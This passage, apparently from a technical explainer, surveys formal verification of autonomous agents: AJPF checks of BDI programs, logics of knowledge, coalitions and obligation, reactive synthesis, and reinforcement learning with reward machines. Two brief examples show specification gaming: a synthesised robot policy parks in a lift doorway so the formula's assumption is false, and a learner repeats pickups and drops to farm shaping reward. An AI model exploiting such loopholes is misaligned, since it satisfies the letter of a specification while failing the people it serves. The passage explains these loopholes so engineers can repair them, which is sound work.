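| It is holding its position | None | 33 | 10 seconds |
| It is holding its position, if repairs work | One thruster | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| It is holding its position or has a broken thruster | Three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes |

The last check ran at about three and a half states per second on a laptop. For three thrusters, proving the stronger conclusion that the satellite holds its position would have required assumptions about the repair of each one. Adding these assumptions lengthens the LTL formula, and the automaton built from it can grow exponentially with its length. In this case the automaton was too large to build in a reasonable time.

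The checks were still worth the effort because they found cases that earlier tests had missed. The team had already tested the program in simulation, with a "gremlin" agent that caused hardware failures at chosen moments, and on physical satellite models in a laboratory. Among the missed cases, a thruster might break after the satellite had already abandoned its manoeuvre, or a repaired thruster might fail again. The developers added plans to handle such cases. Model checking can find them because it tries every moment at which the inputs can change, while a tester has to think of the right moment to break a thruster.

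Speed was also a problem in the convoy study. Kamali and colleagues needed about 12 hours to check a convoy vehicle's agent for properties such as "the vehicle never starts to join the convoy unless it believes the leader has agreed". When they added two procedures for handling communication delays, AJPF failed to verify any property. Another tool, Uppaal, checked the timing of a leader and three followers in less than three seconds, but on a simplified model that the team had built by hand.

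Other teams translate agent programs for existing model checkers. The results apply to the original program only if the translation is correct. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) traces this approach from the language AgentSpeak, whose translation for the checker SPIN was inefficient, to GOAL, whose programs can now be checked with Storm or PRISM. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues wrote a copilot agent in the language Soar and translated it automatically for the checker nuXmv. They verified that the agent meets its requirements in a case study that includes an unreliable sensor and an aborted landing.

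### When the agent is wrong

One objection to checking beliefs is that an agent can pass even when its beliefs don't match the world. A courier that never adds the belief "crashed" satisfies G ¬B crashed even if it hits walls. This can easily happen in ordinary code. The searching robot's plan, for example, adds the belief that it is in the next square before giving the command to move there, so if its wheels were stuck, it would still come to believe that it had been in all nine squares.

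A more recent program has the same feature. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, gave a nuclear inspection robot a separate Gwendolen agent whose only job is to stop it within five centimetres of an obstacle. AJPF proved

G (B too close → F B stopped).

The agent's only plan sends the stop command and then adds the belief "stopped" itself. If a programmer deleted the command but kept the belief, the formula would still be true. The formula also replaces "immediately" in the original requirement with "eventually", because AJPF cannot express deadlines.

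Evidence that the robot stops comes from a separate proof and from laboratory tests. Benjumea and colleagues used the program verifier Dafny to prove that, in a model of the software between the agent and the motors, a stop request replaces every speed command with zero. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles into the robot's way, and it stopped each time. But the agent and the navigation software share one laser scanner, so a fault in the scanner could give both wrong data. The researchers intend to separate the two systems in a final version.

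Dennis and colleagues answer the objection by saying that the accuracy of sensors and motors needs a separate proof. Their cruise-control study is a good example of splitting the proof this way. Other researchers had already proved that cars do not collide if they follow certain rules, one of which allows a car to accelerate freely only at a safe distance from the car in front. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to prove that the agent accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe. Whoever builds the sensor must still show that this belief is correct, which is a well-defined task.

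*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) attempts the whole set of proofs for a simulated rover that inspects 12 points in a nuclear waste store:

| Part of the rover | How the team checked it |
|---|---|
| Decisions | AJPF |
| Sorting radiation readings into green, orange and red | Proof by hand |
| Estimating the rover's position | Reading the code |
| Driving to a given point | 47 simulated trips |

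On the simulated trips, the rover stopped an average of 21.4 centimetres from its target. The tolerance was 25 centimetres, so the paper concludes that this part meets its requirement. However, the worst trip ended 43 centimetres away. That trip alone would make the standard deviation at least 3 centimetres, so the reported figure of 4 millimetres cannot be right. The agent therefore sometimes believes that the rover has arrived when it is outside the tolerance, and the AJPF result does not cover what happens then. The paper acknowledges that the links between the requirements and the separate checks are not formal, and adds runtime monitors as a safeguard.

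The rover also shows why engineers use belief formulas even when they could refer to actions. At first, the team checked that the agent eventually performs the action "inspect" after arriving at a point. This action does not name the point, so an agent that skipped point 4 and inspected point 5 would satisfy the formula for both. The team therefore also checked that the agent believes it has inspected each point. This check matches the requirement better, but it relies on the program to record inspections accurately.

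Separate proofs do not help when an assumption is false. The theorem about the searching robot requires a sensor that is always right, so a similar theorem would not apply to the courier, whose parcel sensor is right 90 per cent of the time. Dennis and colleagues would like to prove statements that allow for such error rates, which requires a probabilistic analysis of how reliable the sensors and actions are. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a framework that includes the uncertainty of neural-network perception in the verification of a whole system. Other assumptions, such as that the survivor stays still, are beyond any engineer's control.

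How much the objection matters depends on the requirement. If the hospital requires the courier to take the short route only when it believes the corridor is clear, the requirement is about belief, and AJPF can check whether the courier meets it for the listed inputs. A requirement never to crash also depends on the sensors, the motors and the people in the corridor. In their slides, Fisher and Dennis say that they can prove that a robot never intends to harm us, but can never prove that it is safe. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) discusses a pilotless aircraft whose agent was checked against part of the Rules of the Air, and similarly calls this kind of analysis necessary but not sufficient.

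### Programs without a list of beliefs

AJPF can work with any BDI language whose interpreter uses its Java data structures for beliefs, goals and intentions. A neural network may steer a courier well without such structures. Its weights contain no entry called "clear" that a checker could look up, so B clear has no defined truth value. Asking a language model what it believes does not solve this, because its answer is another output and may not match whatever produced its actions.

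*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) therefore recommends explicit rules for high-level decisions in safety-critical systems, and neural networks only for tasks that are hard to write as rules, such as recognising objects. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) applies this division to the design of a nuclear rover, which has not yet been built. The courier could use a network to judge from camera images whether the corridor is clear, and AJPF could check what the agent does with the answer. The network's accuracy would then be one of the assumptions in the theorem.

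*Safe-ROS* gives unverified software a larger role. Neural networks or other such software can control the robot in normal operation, while a small, verified agent can override them. This works only if the danger is simple enough to state as a rule and the agent has a safe response. Benjumea and colleagues point out that stopping is not always safe, for example beside a hazard.

For agents built on language models, researchers have instead translated the models' written plans into transition systems and checked those against LTL formulas. This can show that a plan breaks a rule, but not why the language model chose the plan or whether the language model will follow it. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study that had done this at the scale of realistic long tasks, such as software repairs that may take hundreds of actions.

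## Combining time, probability, knowledge and several agents in one specification

AJPF checks what an agent believes and does, but some requirements in a hospital also involve people, deadlines and chance. In an example from Fisher and Dennis, a patient who is in danger believes, with 95 per cent probability, that a helper robot will have the goal of assisting within two minutes. With *p* for the patient, *h* for the helper robot and time in minutes, the formula is

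danger → Bₚ≥0.95 [F[0,2] Goalₕ assist].

| Part | Meaning | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| danger → | The rest applies only if the patient is in danger | A label on the states |
| Bₚ≥0.95 | The patient gives what follows a probability of at least 0.95 | The probability of each trace, and what the patient can observe |
| F[0,2] | Within two minutes | A clock, or steps of known length |
| Goalₕ assist | The helper robot has the goal of assisting | The robot's goals in every state |

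As written, the formula applies to a single moment, so a hospital would need to put G ("always") in front of it. It also does not require the robot to help, or even to adopt the goal. It only requires the patient to expect this.

The patient's probability is averaged over the states the patient cannot tell apart, whereas PCTL uses the probability from the actual state. Suppose the robot is on the patient's ward nine times out of ten. It adopts the goal within two minutes with probability 0.99 when it is there and 0.60 when it is elsewhere. A patient who cannot see the robot averages the two cases, which gives 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951. The formula is therefore true even when the robot is elsewhere, although a PCTL formula with a threshold of 0.95 would be false in that state. If the hospital puts up a screen that shows where its robots are, the patient's probability falls to 0.60 whenever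 the robot is elsewhere, and the formula is then false even though the robot behaves as before.

### Side by side or linked

The simplest way to combine two logics is to keep the axioms of both and add none that connect them. Knowledge and time are the best-studied pair. K φ ("the agent knows φ") is true if φ is true at every point, on any trace, that the agent cannot distinguish from the present one. K φ implies φ because knowledge, unlike belief, cannot be false.

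When no rules link the temporal logic and the logic of knowledge, a program can test satisfiability by switching between them. It treats each formula that begins with K as a plain proposition while it deals with time, and each temporal formula as a plain proposition while it deals with knowledge. If both logics are decidable, the combination often is too. But nothing connects what an agent knows now with what it knows a moment later, so a courier could know that the corridor is blocked and a second later not know it.

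To rule this out, one can assume *perfect recall*, which means that an agent remembers everything it has observed. If agents also always know the time, this adds the axiom

K X φ → X K φ.

If the robot knows now that the lift will be working at the next step, then at the next step it will know that the lift is working. A robot that forgets can violate this.

Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, summarise what such links cost. The earlier work by Halpern and Vardi on which they build distinguishes 96 logics, depending on the language and on what agents remember and learn. For linear time, the cost of deciding whether a formula is true in all models includes these cases:

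| Assumptions about the agents | One agent | Several agents | Several agents, with common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | PSPACE | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| Perfect recall | Doubly exponential time | No fixed tower of exponentials is enough | Highly undecidable |
| No learning, a shared clock and a single starting state | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |

Common knowledge means that everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

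The second row can be explained by drawing each trace as a vertical line, with time running downwards, and placing traces that an agent cannot tell apart next to each other. With perfect recall and a shared clock, two traces that look the same now must have looked the same at every earlier moment, so the picture starts to resemble a grid. A formula can use each row of the grid as a computer's memory and require every row to follow from the one above. Common knowledge makes this easier because it lets the formula refer to a whole row, however long.

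Links do not always make a logic harder, as the third row shows. Under those assumptions, all agents consider the same traces possible at all times, so they all know the same things and the problem reduces to the single-agent case.

Finding the right axiom to link knowledge and time can also be difficult. An early draft of a textbook contained the conjecture that one axiom was enough to describe perfect recall for agents without a shared clock: if an agent knows that φ will always be true, it will always know φ. Van der Meyden showed in 1994 that this axiom was not enough, and Halpern and colleagues use a more complicated one instead.

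### Checking what agents know

Model checking is easier, as it was for the other logics. According to *The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2019), adding knowledge to LTL leaves model checking PSPACE-complete if agents have limited memory. With perfect recall, the complexity depends on how deeply the formula nests the knowledge of *different* agents. "The robot knows that the medicine has arrived" has depth one, and "the robot knows that the nurse knows that the medicine has arrived" has depth two. Depth one is still PSPACE-complete, but each further level adds an exponential to the memory required. Adding common knowledge to perfect recall makes the problem undecidable.

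The exponentials come from tracking what each agent considers possible. The checker builds a larger model, in which a state consists of the real state and, for each agent, the set of states the agent cannot rule out. For the courier's four states and two agents, this gives at most 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 states. For depth two, the checker has to repeat the construction on the larger model, and the limit grows to a 620-digit number.

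Fisher and Dennis's formula also needs the patient's probabilities. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic (Extended Abstract)* (van der Meyden and Patra, 2016) studies this combination of time, knowledge and probability for Markov chains that agents can only partly observe. Model-checking algorithms exist if every temporal operator has a time limit, such as "within two minutes". If agents have perfect recall and the operators have no time limit, model checking is undecidable, even for simple formulas about one agent's probability.

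The G that the hospital needs in front of the formula has no time limit. Checking it therefore means finding out whether any sequence of observations, however long, could push the patient's probability below 0.95. This problem is much like the threshold problems that are undecidable for POMDPs. Limiting the requirement to an eight-hour shift makes it decidable, but if the patient makes one of two possible observations each minute, a shift has up to 2⁴⁸⁰ possible histories.

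Another option is to assume that the patient remembers nothing and goes only by the clock and the current observation, but this helps less than one might expect. The closest decidable logic must exclude some probability thresholds, because covering them all would require solving the Skolem problem. That problem, which dates from the 1930s, is to decide whether a sequence in which each number is a fixed linear combination of earlier ones ever reaches zero, and it was still open when van der Meyden and Patra wrote. Expressing the patient's probabilities also involves multiplying and adding simpler probabilities, and they prove that allowing such combinations in general makes model checking undecidable.

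Leaving out probabilities and fixing the possible beliefs in advance avoids these difficulties. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) examines whether a system that always does what it believes is best can achieve its LTL goals, whatever its surroundings do. In Rakow's example, a car wants to turn across the path of an oncoming car. It should turn if the other car is fast and drive straight on if it is slow. The car believes that red cars are fast and blue ones slow, but its sensor confuses the two colours at a distance. Its first belief is wrong, but this does no harm because the car only has to decide one step later, when the sensor works correctly. Rakow proves that an algorithm can decide whether a suitable way of forming beliefs exists, provided the designer has chosen a finite set of possible beliefs.

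### What a coalition can bring about

The logics so far describe what several agents know, but not what they can achieve together. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) replaces CTL's path quantifiers with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is a group of agents called a coalition. Its models are games in which every agent picks an action in each state, and the combination of actions determines the next state. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F φ is true in a state if the agents in A have policies that make φ true eventually on every trace, whatever the other agents do. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G φ and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ (φ U ψ) work the same way. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ is equivalent to CTL's "some path" quantifier E when the coalition contains all agents, and to its "every path" quantifier A when the coalition is empty.

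Suppose a cleaning robot works in the same two corridors as the courier. In each round, both robots pick a corridor at the same time. The courier reaches the ward if they pick different corridors. Otherwise, it has to go back to the pharmacy and try again.

- ⟨⟨courier, cleaner⟩⟩ F ward is true, because the robots can agree to use different corridors.
- ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩ F ward is false, because whatever policy the courier has, the cleaner might pick the same corridor every time.
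- ⟨⟨cleaner⟩⟩ G ¬ward is also false, because whatever policy the cleaner has, the courier might pick the other corridor.

Neither robot can therefore settle on its own whether the medicine arrives.

If all agents see the full state, checking an ATL formula is hardly more difficult than checking a CTL one. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F ward, the checker works backwards from the ward as it does for EF ward, but it marks a state only if the coalition has a joint action there that leads to a marked state whatever the other agents do. The running time is proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula. But the number of transitions can be large, since ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions in a single state.

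With partial information, an agent must choose the same action after any two histories that look the same to it. If it also has perfect recall, its action can depend on everything it has observed. The original work on ATL stated that model checking is undecidable under these conditions, based on an unpublished result by Yannakakis. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) supplied the missing proof.

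The proof turns any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an endless tape, into a game with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 try to stay out of an error state forever, and agent 3 splits the game into different traces. Each trace represents a tape cell or a separator between two cells, so together the traces represent the whole tape. Agents 1 and 2 each see only one label, and their labels differ. When the machine moves right, agent 1 must take a certain action in the trace for the current cell. It cannot distinguish this trace from the adjacent separator's, so it takes the same action there. Agent 2 cannot distinguish the separator from the next cell, so it passes the move on to that cell in the same way. Any other action leads to the error state. The two agents can avoid the error state forever if and only if the machine never halts, so an algorithm for checking ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ok would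 solve the halting problem.

In this game, each of the two agents sees something that the other does not. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that the problem is decidable for games with hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next. (ATL\* extends ATL as CTL\* extends CTL.) A hospital could create this hierarchy by sending all of the courier's sensor data to the cleaner.

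Definitions also differ on whether an agent has to know which action will work. Under Dima and Ţiplea's definition, a robot that has to turn left on one floor and right on another, but cannot tell them apart, has no policy that works on both. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) uses a looser definition, under which the formula is true if some action works on each floor, even if the actions differ. A true formula therefore does not guarantee that the robot knows which way to turn. Léveillé's tool turns ATL formulas into plans for BDI agents. It generates the plans in advance for every combination of things the agents might not know, because checking a formula after every observation could cause delays.

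### Naming the policies

ATL cannot require one policy to serve two purposes. A hospital might want the courier never to crash, whatever the cleaner does, and also to reach the ward if the cleaner cooperates. The obvious ATL formula is

⟨⟨courier⟩⟩ G ¬crash ∧ ⟨⟨courier, cleaner⟩⟩ F ward.

This can be true because the courier has one policy that avoids crashes, such as never leaving the pharmacy, and another that reaches the ward but sometimes crashes. Strategy logic solves the problem by naming policies, so one can write that the courier has a single policy *x* that avoids a crash whatever policy the cleaner follows and reaches the ward for at least one of the cleaner's policies. The same notation can express that no robot would do better by changing only its own policy.

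Strategy logic contains ATL and ATL\*, but this makes it much harder to check. *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011) proves that model checking is decidable but that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds its running time in the length of the formula. A later paper of the same title by Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2016) shows that satisfiability is highly undecidable. In the one-goal fragment, where each group of policy quantifiers may have only one temporal goal, model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete and satisfiability is in 2EXPTIME, so neither is harder than for ATL\*. This fragment does not cover the courier's requirement, which has two goals for the same policy.

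### Coalitions and chance

PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, combines coalitions with probabilities. In the logic that Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥0.95 [φ] means that coalition C has a policy that makes φ true with probability at least 0.95, whatever the other agents do. Policies may be random, which matters for the two robots in the corridors. If the courier tosses a coin in each round, it has a 0.5 chance of avoiding the cleaner each time, whatever the cleaner does. The probability that it reaches the ward within *k* rounds is therefore 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

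The courier's best guarantee depends on who sees the other's choice first:

| Order of choices | Ward within one round | Ward within five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner chooses after seeing the courier's choice | 0 | 0 |
| Both choose at the same time | 0.5 | 0.969 |
| Courier chooses after seeing the cleaner's choice | 1 | 1 |

The requirement ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩ P≥0.95 [F≤5 ward] is therefore true if both choose at the same time and false if the cleaner can wait to see where the courier goes. The guarantee of 0 in the first row is for the worst possible behaviour by the cleaner. A real cleaning robot does not try to block the courier, so the actual probability may be far higher. When the agents have different goals but are not opponents, PRISM-games can instead look for an equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone.

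The tool can also treat a person as one of the players. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a game in which a human operator chooses a robot's direction and the robot chooses its own speed. The formula ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ P≥0.6 [¬crash U target] means that the operator can get the robot to its target without crashing, with probability at least 0.6, whatever speeds the robot chooses. A more complex model, for a surveillance drone, showed how the operator's accuracy affects the trade-off between finishing quickly and staying out of restricted zones.

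For games where players take turns, checking simple reachability formulas is in both NP and coNP, so a short certificate can confirm either answer. Allowing LTL formulas inside the P operator raises the complexity as steeply as it does for MDPs.

### What an agent ought to do

In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) argue that temporal logic alone is unsuitable for reasoning about duties, which an agent can fail to fulfil. If we write "the car ought to stay in its lane" as G lane, the formula means that the car always stays in its lane. Once the car has left the lane, the formula contradicts the facts. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the formula gives no guidance on what the car should do next.

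Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead use a logic of obligation by the philosopher John Horty. The designer gives each possible future a value. An action is optimal if no other action is better whatever the other agents do, and an agent ought to bring about φ if all its optimal actions guarantee φ. Suppose a car is behind a slower one and could overtake only by driving into oncoming traffic. Staying behind is optimal, so the car ought to stay there. If it overtakes anyway, the best remaining futures are those in which it gets back into its lane, so it ought to get back, and the designer does not have to add a separate rule for this case.

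They apply the logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from Intel's subsidiary Mobileye. The first rule, not to hit anyone from behind, is impossible to follow when a collision has become unavoidable, so they reformulate it as a duty not to cause such a collision deliberately when one could avoid it. They also find that the rules have the undesirable consequence of allowing a car to help cause an accident between two other cars, for example by braking repeatedly. Under the rules, a car is responsible only for accidents between itself and others, so it need not refrain from contributing to other accidents, and in this logic not refraining from something one could avoid is equivalent to doing it.

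Checking whether a system has a given obligation takes time linear in the size of the model and exponential in the length of the formula, not counting the time needed to compute the values. But the logic treats every guaranteed effect of the optimal actions as an obligation. If all of a car's safest actions use little energy, the car is obliged to use little energy, even if the designer never considered energy.

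### Checking in stages

Engineers who want to verify an agent program often avoid a combined logic and divide the work between tools. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2016) describes one approach, in which researchers modified AJPF to export its model of an agent program to the checkers SPIN and PRISM. An engineer can first check what the program decides for each input and then use PRISM to compute how likely the outcomes are.

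The courier's program from the previous section shows what each stage contributes. The robot takes the short route if it believes "clear" and the long route otherwise. Suppose it looks at the corridor before each attempt and believes its sensor. As before, the short route is blocked with probability 0.08 and leads to a crash with probability 0.02.

| Property | Sensor right 90% of the time | Sensor right 70% of the time |
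|---|---|---|
| The robot takes the short route only if it believes "clear" | True | True |
| Probability that it drives into a blocked corridor on the first attempt | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| Probability that it eventually reaches the ward | 0.981 | 0.984 |

AJPF can check the first row, and the sensor's accuracy does not affect the result. The other two rows require probabilities. The robot with the worse sensor drives into a blocked corridor three times as often. It is still slightly more likely to reach the ward, because it more often mistakes a clear corridor for a blocked one and takes the long route, where it cannot crash.

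Izzo and colleagues skip the first stage because they consider AJPF's search too computationally demanding. They designed a simpler BDI language, and a tool translates its programs directly into PRISM models. The programmer adds the probability of each sensor reading and each outcome of an action. If no two plans have the same trigger, the model is a Markov chain. Otherwise, the agent may have to choose between plans, and the model is an MDP. The agent can also run PRISM while it is working to predict the consequences of its options before picking one.

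A state of the translated program records the current beliefs, the beliefs that have just changed and the current step of each plan. A courier with five possible beliefs and two plans of two steps each has at most 2⁵ × 2⁵ × 3 × 3 = 9,216 states, since each plan can also be idle. Ten more beliefs would multiply this limit by about a million, although the program might reach only a small fraction of the states.

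To keep the model small, Izzo and colleagues drop the distinction between beliefs and goals, arguing that it has little practical effect because both can trigger plans. This is reasonable for running a program, but some requirements depend on the distinction. Fisher and Dennis's formula refers to the robot's goal, and the commitment axioms describe when an agent may give up a goal. In the translated model, a goal is just another belief, so the engineer has to remember which beliefs stand for goals and write the rules for keeping them. The model also measures time in reasoning cycles, so "within two minutes" becomes a number of cycles, which is accurate only if the cycles take about equally long.

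Other translations keep more of the agent's structure. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) represents a BDI language using bigraphs, graphs that show how things are nested and how they are linked. A tool generates the transition system and exports it to checkers such as PRISM. Because each state still contains the agent's intentions and their status, a CTL formula can require, for example, that an intention is never marked "pending" while the agent is working on it.

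At the other extreme, *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) models an aircraft's decisions directly, without starting from an agent program. The pilotless aircraft searches an arena for objects and collects them, and small simulations provide the figures for its actions. This keeps the model manageable, but the results apply to the aircraft's real program only if the program makes the same decisions as the model.

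An engineer could also split Fisher and Dennis's requirement. AJPF could check that the helper robot eventually adopts the goal of assisting once it believes the patient is in danger, and PRISM could compute the probability that it does so within two minutes. These checks leave out the patient's belief. In the example at the start, PRISM would return 0.99 when the robot is on the ward and 0.60 when it is elsewhere. The engineer also has to model what the patient can see to find out whether the patient would expect help with probability 0.951 or 0.60.

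## From a formula to behaviour: synthesis and reinforcement learning

The checks so far start from an existing policy, and writing one by hand is laborious. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe self-driving cars that choose lanes and cross junctions by following a hand-written state machine. A simple one has fewer than five states. Handling the special cases that turn up in testing can take three interacting machines with more than 20 states each. Together these machines have over 8,000 combinations of states and are almost impossible to debug. The alternative is to start from the formula and compute a policy that satisfies it.

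### A game against the environment

In reactive synthesis, the environment and the policy take turns for ever. In each round, the environment sets the inputs, such as whether a nurse presses the call button, and then the policy sets the outputs, such as where the robot goes. The policy must make the formula true whatever the inputs are.

Realizability, the existence of a policy that guarantees the formula whatever the environment does, is a stronger requirement than satisfiability. For example, G (leave ↔ X call) requires the robot to leave the pharmacy exactly when a nurse is about to call. Some traces satisfy this formula, but no policy can guarantee it, because the environment can wait to see whether the robot leaves, then withhold the call if it does and make the call if it doesn't.

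As in LTL checking on MDPs, the classical algorithm translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. It then treats the automaton's states as positions in a game and computes those from which the policy can force an accepting run.

Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. A short formula can require an enormous policy. Suppose a nurse reads out a list of ward codes, each *n* bits long, and then asks the robot whether a particular code was on the list. An LTL formula of length roughly *n*² can state this task, because it only has to match the code in the question against one earlier code, bit by bit. But the nurse could ask about any code, so the policy has to store which codes were on the list. With three bits there are 8 codes and 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, each of which needs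 its own memory state. With *n* bits there are 2ⁿ codes, so the number of combinations is doubly exponential in *n*.

### A cheaper form of specification

In 2006 Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar presented a much faster algorithm for formulas of a restricted form, GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". These formulas say that if certain assumptions about the environment are true, the policy meets certain guarantees. Both sides may contain only three kinds of condition:

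- conditions on the starting state
- rules about single steps, which compare the present state with the next one
- goals of the form GF p, which must come true infinitely often.

A hospital with a lift might use

GF free → (GF pharmacy ∧ GF ward),

where "free" means that the lift is ready and nothing stands in its doorway. If the lift is free infinitely often, the robot must visit both the pharmacy and the ward infinitely often.

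Since no rule refers to more than one step ahead, the algorithm can solve the game on the joint states of robot and environment without building a large automaton. The policy pursues its goals in rotation and only has to store which one comes next. For each goal, the algorithm looks for states from which the robot can either force progress towards the goal or keep some assumption false for ever. The running time is at most cubic in the number of joint states. For the hospital with ten doors and 4,096 states, that is about 69 billion steps in the worst case, which a computer can manage, but each extra door doubles the number of states.

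Engineers can often rewrite a requirement into the right form. For example, they can express "every call is eventually followed by a delivery" by adding a variable "pending", which a call switches on and a delivery switches off, and requiring GF ¬pending. Adding variables cannot turn FG ward into this form, so a robot that must eventually remain in the ward forever may need a more general algorithm.

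### Policies that break their own assumptions

An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false. In the lift example, the robot can therefore satisfy the formula by parking in the lift doorway for ever. The lift is then never free, so the assumption is false and the formula no longer requires the robot to do anything for the hospital. This is a correct solution to the problem as stated, and a GR(1) algorithm may well return it, since keeping an assumption false is one of the two options it searches for.

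One repair is to rewrite the assumption so that the robot cannot make it false. With GF (free ∨ robot in doorway), parking in the doorway makes the assumption true, and the robot still has to deliver. This works if the engineer notices the loophole. In 2019, Rupak Majumdar, Piterman and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck offered a more general repair, an algorithm that accepts only policies that always leave the environment able to meet its assumptions. Its running time grows at the same rate as ordinary GR(1) synthesis. For the lift, the extra condition amounts to AG EF free, which LTL cannot express.

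### Learning from a formula

Synthesis needs a model of the environment. In reinforcement learning, an agent starts without one, tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, after each step. It learns a policy that maximises the expected total reward. Designers usually discount later rewards by multiplying the reward after *t* steps by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

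A reward that depends only on the robot's location cannot express "collect the medicine, then take it to the ward", because it would also pay a robot that arrives empty-handed. A reward machine supplies the missing memory. It is a finite automaton, often built from a formula, with a reward on each transition:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed | Robot picks up the medicine | Carrying | 0 |
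| Carrying | Robot drops the medicine | Empty-handed | 0 |
| Carrying | Robot enters the ward | Delivered | 1 |
| Empty-handed or carrying | Robot crashes | Failed | 0 |

The learner tracks the machine's state alongside the robot's location and treats each pair as one state. An ordinary learning algorithm can then solve the task, because the best action depends only on the current pair. Because the machine's rules are known, the learner can also learn more from each trip. When the robot enters the ward empty-handed, the learner can calculate the reward the same move would have earned if the robot had been carrying the medicine.

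With a single reward at the end, a robot that moves at random may take a long time to earn anything. A designer might therefore add a reward of 0.5 for each pickup. But the robot can then keep picking up the medicine and dropping it forever. With γ = 0.9 and a pickup every two steps, this earns 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.6, while a delivery earns at most 1.5.

The standard remedy gives each machine state a value, called a potential, and adds γ times the new potential minus the old one to every reward. Suppose γ is 0.9, "carrying" has a potential of 0.5 and all other states have 0. A pickup then adds 0.45 to the reward. A drop one step later subtracts 0.5, which is discounted to 0.45, so the two cancel. These added rewards speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

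### What experience cannot guarantee

For goals without a deadline, there may be no upper limit on the experience a learner needs. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) examines when an algorithm can guarantee a good policy in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's chance of satisfying the formula must be within ε of the best possible. The amount of experience required may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

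Their counterexample is a pair of three-state MDPs. In hospital terms, a robot stands in a corridor with two identical doors. Each attempt to open a door succeeds with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing happens. In one hospital, the left door leads to the ward and the right to a storeroom that the robot can never leave. In the other, the doors are swapped. The goal is F ward, and a robot that knows which hospital it is in can reach the ward with probability 1.

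Until a door opens, the robot has no evidence either way. Any choice that leads to the ward in one hospital leads to the storeroom in the other, so a policy's chances of success in the two hospitals always add up to 1. It can be close to optimal in only one of them. The probability that no door opens in *N* attempts is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and in that case the learner does no better than a coin toss in at least one hospital. Keeping the probability of failure below δ therefore requires

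N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this means 22 attempts if *p* is 0.1, 2,302 if it is 0.001 and about 2.3 million if it is one in a million. No fixed number of attempts the hospital allows is enough for every value of *p*.

The goal "never enter the storeroom" is also unlearnable in the same two hospitals, although it is a safety property. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is learnable in their sense exactly when its truth can always be decided within some fixed number of steps. Every other formula has a trace that ends in a loop, where the verdict could still change after any number of rounds. The proof uses this loop as the corridor and the two possible endings as the rooms behind the doors. The result holds even if the learner can sample any action in any state without travelling there. Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on the two-door problem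 with *p* from 0.1 down to 0.001, and the experience needed for a reliable policy kept growing as *p* fell.

A deadline removes the problem because it makes unlikely doors unimportant. If *p* is 0.001 and the robot has ten steps, even the best policy reaches the ward with probability only about 0.01. Choosing the wrong door can therefore reduce the probability of reaching the ward by no more than about 0.01.

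Knowing a minimum probability also helps. If the hospital knows that every door that can open does so at least once in 100 attempts on average, 230 attempts are enough for δ = 0.05. Other algorithms give weaker guarantees, returning a policy with the best error bound they can derive. In the worst case that bound is 1, which gives no information.

Discounting acts as a gradual deadline, and Yang and colleagues conjectured that discounted versions of LTL are learnable. But discounting can change which policy is best. Suppose the courier earns 1 for reaching the ward, discounted by the number of steps:

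| Discount factor | Always the short route | Always the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.866 | 0.863 |
| 0.99 | 0.967 | 0.986 |
| No discount | 0.978 | 1 |

With γ = 0.9, the learner settles on the short route, which is faster but carries a 2 per cent chance of a crash. The long route is better only if γ is above about 0.914. That threshold depends on the transition probabilities, so a designer who does not know them cannot be sure that any particular γ is high enough.

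### Formulas and rewards compared

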